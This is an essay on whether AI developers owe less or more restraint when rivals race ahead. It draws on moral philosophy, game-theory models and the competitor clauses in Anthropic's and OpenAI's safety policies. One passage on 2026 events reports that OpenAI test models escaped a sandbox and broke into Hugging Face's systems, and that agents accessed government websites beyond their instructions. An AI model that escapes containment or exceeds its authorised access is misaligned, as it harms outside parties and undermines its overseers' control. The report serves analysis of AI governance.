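# Do Rivals' Failures of Restraint Lower or Raise an AI Developer's Obligations?

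## What is being asked when rivals hold back less than they should?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, compete for customers, investors and researchers. Leaders of several of these companies believe that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and that developers should lower the risk by showing restraint, which means pausing, delaying or withholding a model, or paying for safeguards. Restraint is expensive, and a company that goes first can lose ground to rivals that do not follow. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced AI work. The statement says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. But the leading companies could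 in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted. This raises the moral question of what a developer owes once its rivals have failed to do their part.

In a hypothetical case, five developers have each finished a model of about the same ability, and each owes the world two precautions. It must hold its model back for three months while its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it must pay 100 million dollars towards a 500-million-dollar programme of shared safety research that benefits everyone. Four of the five defect, meaning that they fail to show restraint they owe, whether or not they promised it. They release at once and pay nothing. The fifth has not yet released or paid. There are four possible views of what it now owes.

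- Its duty lapses. It may match its rivals, lowering its own precautions to their level.
- Its duty stays at a fair share, which is what it would have to contribute if everyone complied. It owes 100 million dollars and not a cent more.
- Its duty grows to include slack, the part of the common task that the defectors left undone. It owes up to 500 million dollars, if it can afford that much.
- Its duty is unaffected, because it never depended on what the others did.

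The fair-share answer differs from the last one in how it sets the fifth developer's obligation, although on both the developer does what it would have done anyway. The 100 million dollars is a fifth of a joint bill and would have been 50 million with ten developers, whereas the three months of testing is not a share of any total. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, studies problems structured like the joint bill, in which many agents can avert a harm by acting together and share the responsibility for averting it, and there is a fair way to divide that responsibility. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, calls the two main positions on such problems Fair Shares and Slack-Taking. Bajaj reports that Fair Shares is the more prominent, although it can seem callous when people are in dire need and someone could easily do more.

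The answer can therefore vary among a single developer's duties. Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* illustrates this with three everyday cases. Sandra is very rich and gives her fair share to relieve poverty, while nobody else gives anything. She could give far more at little cost to herself, and many people would think she should. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform. More hours from him would achieve little because the campaign needs more people, so his fair share may be all he owes. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but the protest will work only if enough others join, and none will, so he may not have to go at all.

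The fifth developer could be in all three positions at once. Its money for shared research resembles Sandra's, its lobbying for a safety law resembles Hugh's campaigning, and a pause that improves safety only if all five developers pause resembles Jason's protest. Its duty not to lie about its test results seems different, since it is hard to see how lies by four rivals could make a fifth lie acceptable. Valentini doubts that any master principle covers every case, and suggests that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power. That standard depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. In all three cases, though, the verdict depends on what further effort would achieve.

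### Ideal and nonideal theory

Philosophers treat these problems as part of nonideal theory. The label goes back to John Rawls, who, as Valentini explains, worked out his theory of justice by assuming that everyone does what justice requires and that conditions are good enough for a just society to be possible. Nonideal theory drops at least one of these assumptions, which together define ideal theory.

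When five housemates ask what cleaning rota would be fair, assuming all five will stick to it, they are asking a question about full compliance. If two of them then stop cleaning, the other three have to decide what to do about a sink full of somebody else's dishes, which is a question about partial compliance. If instead the pipes freeze and nobody can wash up, the situation is still nonideal, but no one has done anything wrong.

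Rawls gave ideal theory priority. In his ideal society, as May (2021) describes it in *Why Strict Compliance?*, institutions are perfectly just and everyone acts as justice requires in upholding them. Valentini reports the complaint that such a theory can be used to identify who has failed to do their share, but not to decide whether others should do it for them. The five-developer case has the same gap. The figure of 100 million dollars assumes full compliance, so it is enough to show that the four defectors fell short, but not to settle what the fifth developer should do about them.

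The question also depends on who is asking. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* separates the question facing someone who means to comply while others do not from the question facing someone who writes requirements for people likely to fall short of them. The example assumes that the fifth developer is conscientious, but a real company stands to profit from concluding that its duty has lapsed. Permission to match rivals might be harmless if given to the conscientious developer but disastrous as a published rule for real companies.

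### Facts, fairness and blame

When rivals fail to hold back, that can change what a developer's act will cause, how fairly the burden of restraint is shared, and how much blame the developer deserves if it also fails. One of these can change without the others, and people can easily mistake an argument that establishes one change for an argument about another.

Rivals' failures can change the facts that bear on a developer's obligations. With four untested models already on sale, three months of delay by the fifth developer may prevent less harm than it would have done, and may lose it more customers. Its money may do more good than before, because no one else is paying, or none at all if the programme cannot start without the full sum. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a simpler case of this kind from the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, ten adults stand on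 the shore, and each adult ought to rescue one child. Nine adults walk away. The tenth can still save all ten children, and on what Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the "makes-no-difference view" she must, just as she would if a fallen tree had blocked the other nine. Her task has grown tenfold, but on this view it makes no difference whether bad people or a tree caused it to grow.

The fallen tree example can also test whether a view rests on consequences or fairness. Suppose the four rivals had set their money aside in good faith and a bank failure had wiped it out. The shortfall would be the same 400 million dollars as if they had simply kept the money. Someone who thinks the fifth developer should cover it in the first case but not the second must therefore be relying on some idea of fairness rather than on consequences.

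It is plainly unfair for one company to pay for everybody while the other four keep the savings. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that such unfairness does not cancel the duty, and that people must take up the slack in rescues. Those who leave it to others wrong the people they fail to help, and they also treat whoever steps in unfairly, a second wrong called "burden dumping". Liam Murphy, the best-known defender of fair shares, disagrees about rescue and similar duties to help. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain his view, a duty to help belongs to a group, which then divides it, whereas each individual separately owes it to everyone not to harm them. So even if Murphy is right about the 100 million dollars, whether his argument covers releasing an untested model depends on whether the release counts as failing to help or as doing harm.

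To judge blame, we need to distinguish justifications from excuses, as lawyers and moral philosophers do. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, all things considered. A passer-by who smashes a car window on a hot day to free a trapped child has damaged someone's property but done nothing wrong. An excuse grants that the act was wrong but lessens or removes the blame. A new parent who has not slept for three nights and screams at a colleague over something trivial should not have done it, but most colleagues will forgive it. The passer-by is free to do the same again, and bystanders are free to help, whereas the parent owes an apology and should try not to repeat the outburst.

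A company could offer "our rivals were doing it" as a justification or as an excuse, and companies do not always make clear which. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was unusually definite in September 2026, when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Read strictly, his statement rules out competitive pressure as a justification for recklessness but not as an excuse.

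### Which game the developers are playing

Rivals' reactions also affect what the fifth developer can achieve. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of a race.

The better known of the two is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply it to a race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every intellectual task. In the table, the first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

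| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the developer either way, and the rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 3 each would get if both held back.

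The second picture is the assurance game, which *The Manhattan Trap (2025)* calls a trust dilemma and uses to model a race between the United States and China.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Developer races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a developer whose rival holds back does best to hold back as well, because a race is dangerous even for the winner. Racing makes sense only as protection against a rival that races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the choice depends on how confident each developer is that the other will hold back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma the values are 3*p* and 2 + 2*p*, so racing is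 better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

In an assurance game, inspections that make rivals' conduct visible may be enough to stop a race, while in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines. There is also a moral difference, because the prediction that a self-interested rival will race whatever we do is sound in a prisoner's dilemma but may be false in an assurance game, where a developer that acts on it can bring about the defection it feared. Once rivals have irrevocably raced, racing gives the developer the higher payoff in both games, 2 against 0 in one and 1 against 0 in the other. Which game the developer is in therefore matters most before the four defect, and again when the next models are due. The payoffs in both tables measure self-interest, so they don't settle what anyone ought to do.

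Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI racing. They think racing is more dangerous, and victory less decisive, than advocates of racing suppose, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. Their numbers support this only narrowly. Racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 in either case) and better if the rival races (1 rather than 0), so a self-interested player with even slight doubt about the rival would race. Their case depends more on the claim that holding back makes opponents substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race regardless.

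In other models, the answer depends on the size of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither firm gains by departing. When it is moderate, both racing and a slower, safer pace can be equilibria, as in an assurance game. When it is high, only the slower pace is an equilibrium. That pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

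*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* has a similar threshold. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each and two unsafe players can expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the chance that a player loses everything to accumulated risk. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones once *p* exceeds about 13%.

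Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a compatible result for states. As the perceived harm from losing control of AI rises relative to the benefit of winning, pausing can become each side's best choice. They also find a case that neither table captures, in which the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. All these payoffs are assumptions, and none of the models can establish how dangerous the real race is. But the models do give a reason to distrust anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma without first saying how large the risk is.

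### Whether the rival has defected at all

Roussel and colleagues' word "perceived" also matters for the moral question. Calling the four developers defectors assumes that they owed the precautions. The invented case stipulates that they did, but a real rival that thinks the risk is small will deny that it owes them. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds each company responsible for making its own technology safe and has kept his distance from calls for a coordinated slowdown. His reason, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026), is that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe. A company that believes this and keeps up its speed is fully meeting its obligations by its own standards.

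Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that "noncompliance" can mean only wrongful conduct, or any conduct that falls short of a standard, however innocent. If the rival is honestly and reasonably mistaken about the danger, the fifth developer faces the same hazards and the same shortfall in restraint as before, but has a weaker complaint of unfairness. If the rival is right that the danger is smaller than the fifth developer thought, the rival has not defected. The fifth developer then also owes less than it thought, because of the smaller risk and not because of its rivals' behaviour.

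## What do AI developers say they will do if rivals do not hold back?

Since September 2023, several AI developers have published voluntary safety policies that set out the dangers they will test for, the safeguards they will add as their models improve, and the conditions under which they will stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written that they expect to require less of themselves if a rival is careless, though they arrive at this in nearly opposite ways.

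### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, out of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the old commitment as holding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

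Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now keeps two lists, one of precautions it expects to take whatever other companies do, and a more ambitious one of precautions it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it cannot commit to following the second list if other companies do not, because this is a collective action problem, which no single participant can solve. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe.

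Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change. First, its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

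The difficulty of building the safeguards only partly explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The old policy called for a pause when Anthropic could not build a safeguard, and a company can pause without building one. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic also had to claim that pausing while rivals continued could do harm.

Anyone who took the 2023 policy as a binding promise could accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, since the company removed the hardest commitment before it came due. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic insider posted in a personal capacity on the day of the change, argues that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not adhering to similar ones. Its author concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves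 to the mast".

That answers the charge that Anthropic violated the policy's terms, but it is a weaker answer to people who relied on the impression. The timing is also open to question. Suppose someone promises to help a friend move house on Saturday unless it rains, then cancels on Thursday because of the forecast. Giving notice is better than not turning up, but the condition for cancelling hasn't yet been met. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the rest press on, "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, it also credits OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. So Anthropic relied more on a prediction about its rivals than on anything they had already done.

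### When Anthropic must still delay

Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on rivals. For example, it has committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The commitments that do depend on rivals are in Appendix A of the policy. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The table's last row adds the case of a careless rival, for which Anthropic made no specific commitment.

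| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
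| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or beat it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor with a comparable model is careless | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | No |

Anthropic applies the term "highly capable" to a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to a situation in which AI's own contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Neither duty to delay applies until then, however careful the rivals are. That point may not be far off. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as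 fast with AI's help. Anthropic's test is slightly different because it also compares progress with the fastest sustained pace the company saw before AI contributed much to research.

If all five models in the earlier example were highly capable, the fifth developer would have no firm duty to delay under these rules. It has no lead, because four comparable models are already on sale, and its competitors are not careful. The result would be the same if three of the four had been careful and only one had released an untested model, because Anthropic's commitment depends on *every* relevant competitor being careful. A careless company that is years behind wouldn't count as a relevant competitor.

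Even when Anthropic leads, this commitment requires a delay no longer than its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If so, the commitment could seldom require a delay of more than a few months, even if the safety work needed a year.

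Anthropic may still pause when rivals are careless, but it no longer promises to. In version 3.1 of its policy, dated 2 April 2026, it added that it may consider pausing even where Appendix A does not require it. The strongest wording in the current text is "strongly consider", which leaves Anthropic free to decide against a pause.

Rivals' carelessness can add to Anthropic's duties in one respect. Anthropic may want to defend going ahead partly by pointing to marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose, rather than absolute risk, the danger of the model in itself. If it does so when the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must describe how its competitors compare, explain how that affected its judgement, and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. Where marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and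 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These duties require Anthropic to explain its decision and, by implication, to lobby, but not to slow down.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI begins from a strict rule and then makes an exception. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, it requires safeguards during development as well. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version, the company added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

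- It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

This does not allow OpenAI to simply match a rival. Suppose a rival releases a model that freely explains a dangerous laboratory technique. OpenAI might relax a filter that blocks the same explanation, arguing that anyone who wants it can already get it. It could not use the release to justify dropping its other filters, since that would add risk and might lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. An internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides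 oversight. Outsiders can readily check only one condition, the public acknowledgement.

The two companies also differ in what they do when they don't know how careful their rivals are, which matters because outsiders can't easily see how well a company has secured its models. If OpenAI doesn't know whether a rival was careless, it has not confirmed that anything changed, so its strict rule stands. If Anthropic doesn't know whether its rivals are careful, it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to match them, so it has no firm duty to delay unless it leads. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgement. A developer that wanted rivals' conduct to loosen its duties only when that conduct is proven would do better to copy OpenAI's structure.

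OpenAI's exception for careless rivals seems to stand for now, but the company's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework could narrow, widen or remove it. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about legal compliance, confirmed that the Preparedness Framework would stay in use. On 18 August the company announced the rewrite, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to the company's newest model, Astra. By 28 September OpenAI had set out early guidelines for the safety evidence it thinks developers should need before continuing their most advanced training, and was "working on a framework" to codify them (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). No finished replacement for the Preparedness Framework appears to be public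 as of early December.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. One element it identifies is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put suitable safeguards in place, which resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise.

A company's commitment to halt could hold whatever its rivals do, or the company could qualify it elsewhere in the same policy, as OpenAI did. METR also found that companies plan to update their policies periodically, so even an unqualified commitment may not last long. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may not share the position of either Anthropic or OpenAI. At Meta, Zuckerberg's view that each company must make its own technology safe suggests that a company's duty does not depend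 on what its rivals do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Both companies later held back in ways that their competitor clauses did not require, beginning with OpenAI. In July, models it was testing escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks and had put its largest training run on hold. Constantin reported that it also required a new kind of monitoring on its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing.

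Four days before OpenAI paused, its closest competitor, Anthropic, had publicly declined to do so. Anthropic maintained that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. This was not clearly defection, because Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. If it was right, it did not owe the same pause.

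*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff that month about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had disclosed cases in which its AI agents exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems thought "didn't quite meet the bar".

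On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. The Straits Times reported that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

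Both companies tied the end of their pauses to their own progress on safety, and neither made a rival's restraint a condition. This is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back unilaterally, at least for weeks at a time. OpenAI has said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pauses are weaker evidence about what either company thinks it is obliged to do, because a company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems has selfish reasons to stop. The head of one AI safety nonprofit told Axios that without the August pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers.

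Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though this hurts it in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders may miss.

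In the other step Amodei announced on 30 November, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends that all developers wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own.

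If every developer would owe 60 to 90 days under full compliance, then 14 days is less than Anthropic's fair share, and Anthropic appears to be doing less because it is acting alone. The Straits Times attributed the gap to competitive and investor pressure. Amodei can reply that the period is experimental, that it may grow, and that even two weeks stops a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. He might also think that a law should demand more than morality requires of a company acting alone. None of these replies explains why the period should be 14 days.

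### Asking for rules that bind everyone

The companies have also tried to make sure that no developer has to hold back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic supported *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' appeal to the US government, according to a headline from The Information that The AI Daily Brief collected. Signing it did not commit any company to slow down if the government did nothing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action among developers, along with government measures to shift their incentives and make monitoring easier.

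Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast developers can move. He rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen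 if a company broke the rules. Those gaps are serious because an agreement that nobody can check leaves each developer with the same doubts about its rivals as before.

Both essays also contain a pledge that, taken literally, makes no exception for rivals. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The leaders of both companies therefore seem to accept that some conduct is wrong whatever rivals do, even though their formal policies let rivals' conduct affect their obligations in less extreme cases. A pledge in an essay is easier to abandon than a policy with procedures attached, and Anthropic has already revised such a policy.

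The table sorts these policies and acts under the four answers to the case of the five developers. For acts, it shows only which answer the conduct fits, since a company can do what a duty requires for some other reason. No entry commits a developer to making up for a large part of what others fail to do, for example by pausing longer because others will not pause at all.

| Policy or act | Closest answer | Why |
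|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Duty unaffected | It applied whatever other developers did, though Anthropic could revise it |
| Precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of rivals | Duty unaffected | Rivals' carelessness does not release the company from them |
| Anthropic's commitments to delay highly capable models | Duty lapses | One careless rival with a comparable model is enough to remove the firm duty, though Anthropic may still choose to pause |
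| Anthropic's extra reporting when it relies on marginal risk | Duty grows slightly | It must explain more and report its efforts to secure regulation |
| OpenAI's April 2025 exception | Duty partly lapses | OpenAI may relax its requirements under four conditions, but not down to the rival's level |
| OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026 | Duty unaffected | OpenAI tied them to its own safeguards |
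| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Duty unaffected | Anthropic tied it to its own progress on safety |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Between lapse and fair share | It is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends |
| Pledges to stop rather than lose control or build unsafely | Duty unaffected | Neither pledge has an exception for rivals |
| *Pacing the Frontier* and OpenAI's proposed shared limits | None of the four | They seek full compliance and leave open what a developer owes without it |

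## If a rival will do it anyway, is it still wrong to do it?

OpenAI and Anthropic, like some other companies, leave themselves room to argue that a precaution serves little purpose once a rival has released a similar model without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, some openly and some by implication, to the risk their models add beyond that already posed by competitors' models.

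The argument's strength depends partly on what kind of duty restraint is. Testing a model before release looks more like a duty not to endanger people, such as a driver's duty to stay sober, than a share in a common task, such as the payment to the joint research fund. Each driver owes the duty to stay sober in full to every pedestrian, even if other drivers are drunk.

Other people's crimes seldom change the harm one's own crime would do. Burgling a house is no less harmful because someone else has burgled the house next door. But sometimes the harm has already been done. If a vandal has smashed a shop window, a second stone thrown through the hole breaks nothing. A developer can therefore accept the duty not to endanger people and still cite its rivals, by arguing that everyone its release would endanger is already in the same danger.

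### Glover's bandits

The classic discussion of this reasoning is Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Suppose an arms dealer says that if he doesn't sell rifles to a murderous regime, another dealer will. Glover thinks most people would probably not take this defence very seriously, yet it is very hard to refute. It is especially hard for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, because the dealer's refusal saves nobody if the same rifles reach the same soldiers on the same day.

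Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to count. He answers the second claim with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred baked beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's whole plate. The bandits then have moral doubts, so in the next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

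Glover answers with his Principle of Divisibility. When harm is a matter of degree and it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act causes a hundredth of the harm. He does not apply the principle where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, since one vote either changes the result or changes nothing.

The principle rules out the bandits' excuse but not the arms dealer's, because the dealer's sale is a large contribution that replaces somebody else's. Side effects matter more in the dealer's case. Glover points out that people who act independently reduce the social pressure on everyone else to go along. He also thinks that if the no-difference argument became popular, people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. The course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explain that his solution is to keep the idea secret.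 AI developers have instead put the argument into published policies, where any rival can copy it, though outsiders can also check the reasoning.

### Parfit's gunmen

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a reply that does not rely on side effects. Two gunmen, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. X can truthfully say that the man would have died whatever X did, and so can Y. If that were a complete defence, two people would have killed a man and neither would have done anything wrong. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined because it has more than enough causes. Parfit concludes that an act may be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

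Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that his exposure at the other four would have killed him anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five companies liable.

To keep bystanders out of the set, Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who could have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. For the gunmen, that group is X and Y together. In another of his cases, X has poisoned a man, who will soon die in pain. Y can save a different person's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. If X had not given the poison, Y would not have done this, so the smallest group is X alone, and Parfit thinks Y acts rightly.

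For AI developers, the result of this test depends a lot on what the second company would have done if its rival had held back. Suppose two companies release models that explain how to make the same pathogen, and either model would be enough for an attacker. If the second company would have released its model regardless, it is in the position of a gunman. If it would have held back, the rival could have prevented the harm by itself, and the smallest group is the rival alone. That doesn't settle whether the second company may release its model, because Y had a life to save and a company may have only revenue to gain. If each company releases only because it expects the other to, either could have prevented the harm, and neither can shift the responsibility to the other. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these cases a real company is in.

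Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to ignore small chances and tiny effects. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he traces the habit to a morality that developed in small communities, where people could see the results of what they did. Shrader-Frechette's *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) raises the issue for Chernobyl and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly caused many people imperceptible harm. With AI, the harm to each person could be enormous and the chance small. An extra one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths.

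### Three ways for risks to add up

A careless release could resemble the second bullet, the burglary at number 14 or the stone through the broken window, depending on how developers' risks combine. Three simple models, each with five developers that can be careful or careless, show how much this matters. The numbers are only illustrations.

In the first model, the danger is a catastrophic accident, and each of five developers has an independent chance of causing one. That chance is 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. The total risk is 1 minus the chance that none of them causes an accident. If all five are careful, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one becomes careless, it is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.95), or 8.7%, so that developer's carelessness adds 3.8 percentage points.

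Now suppose the other four are careless. If the fifth is careful, the total risk is 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.99), or 19.4%. If it is careless too, the total is 22.6%. Its carelessness now adds 3.3 percentage points, about 85% of what it added before, even though every rival has become five times as dangerous. It adds slightly less because a rival might have caused a catastrophe anyway. For that possibility to halve the added risk, the four rivals alone would have to pose a 50% risk, or about 16% each.

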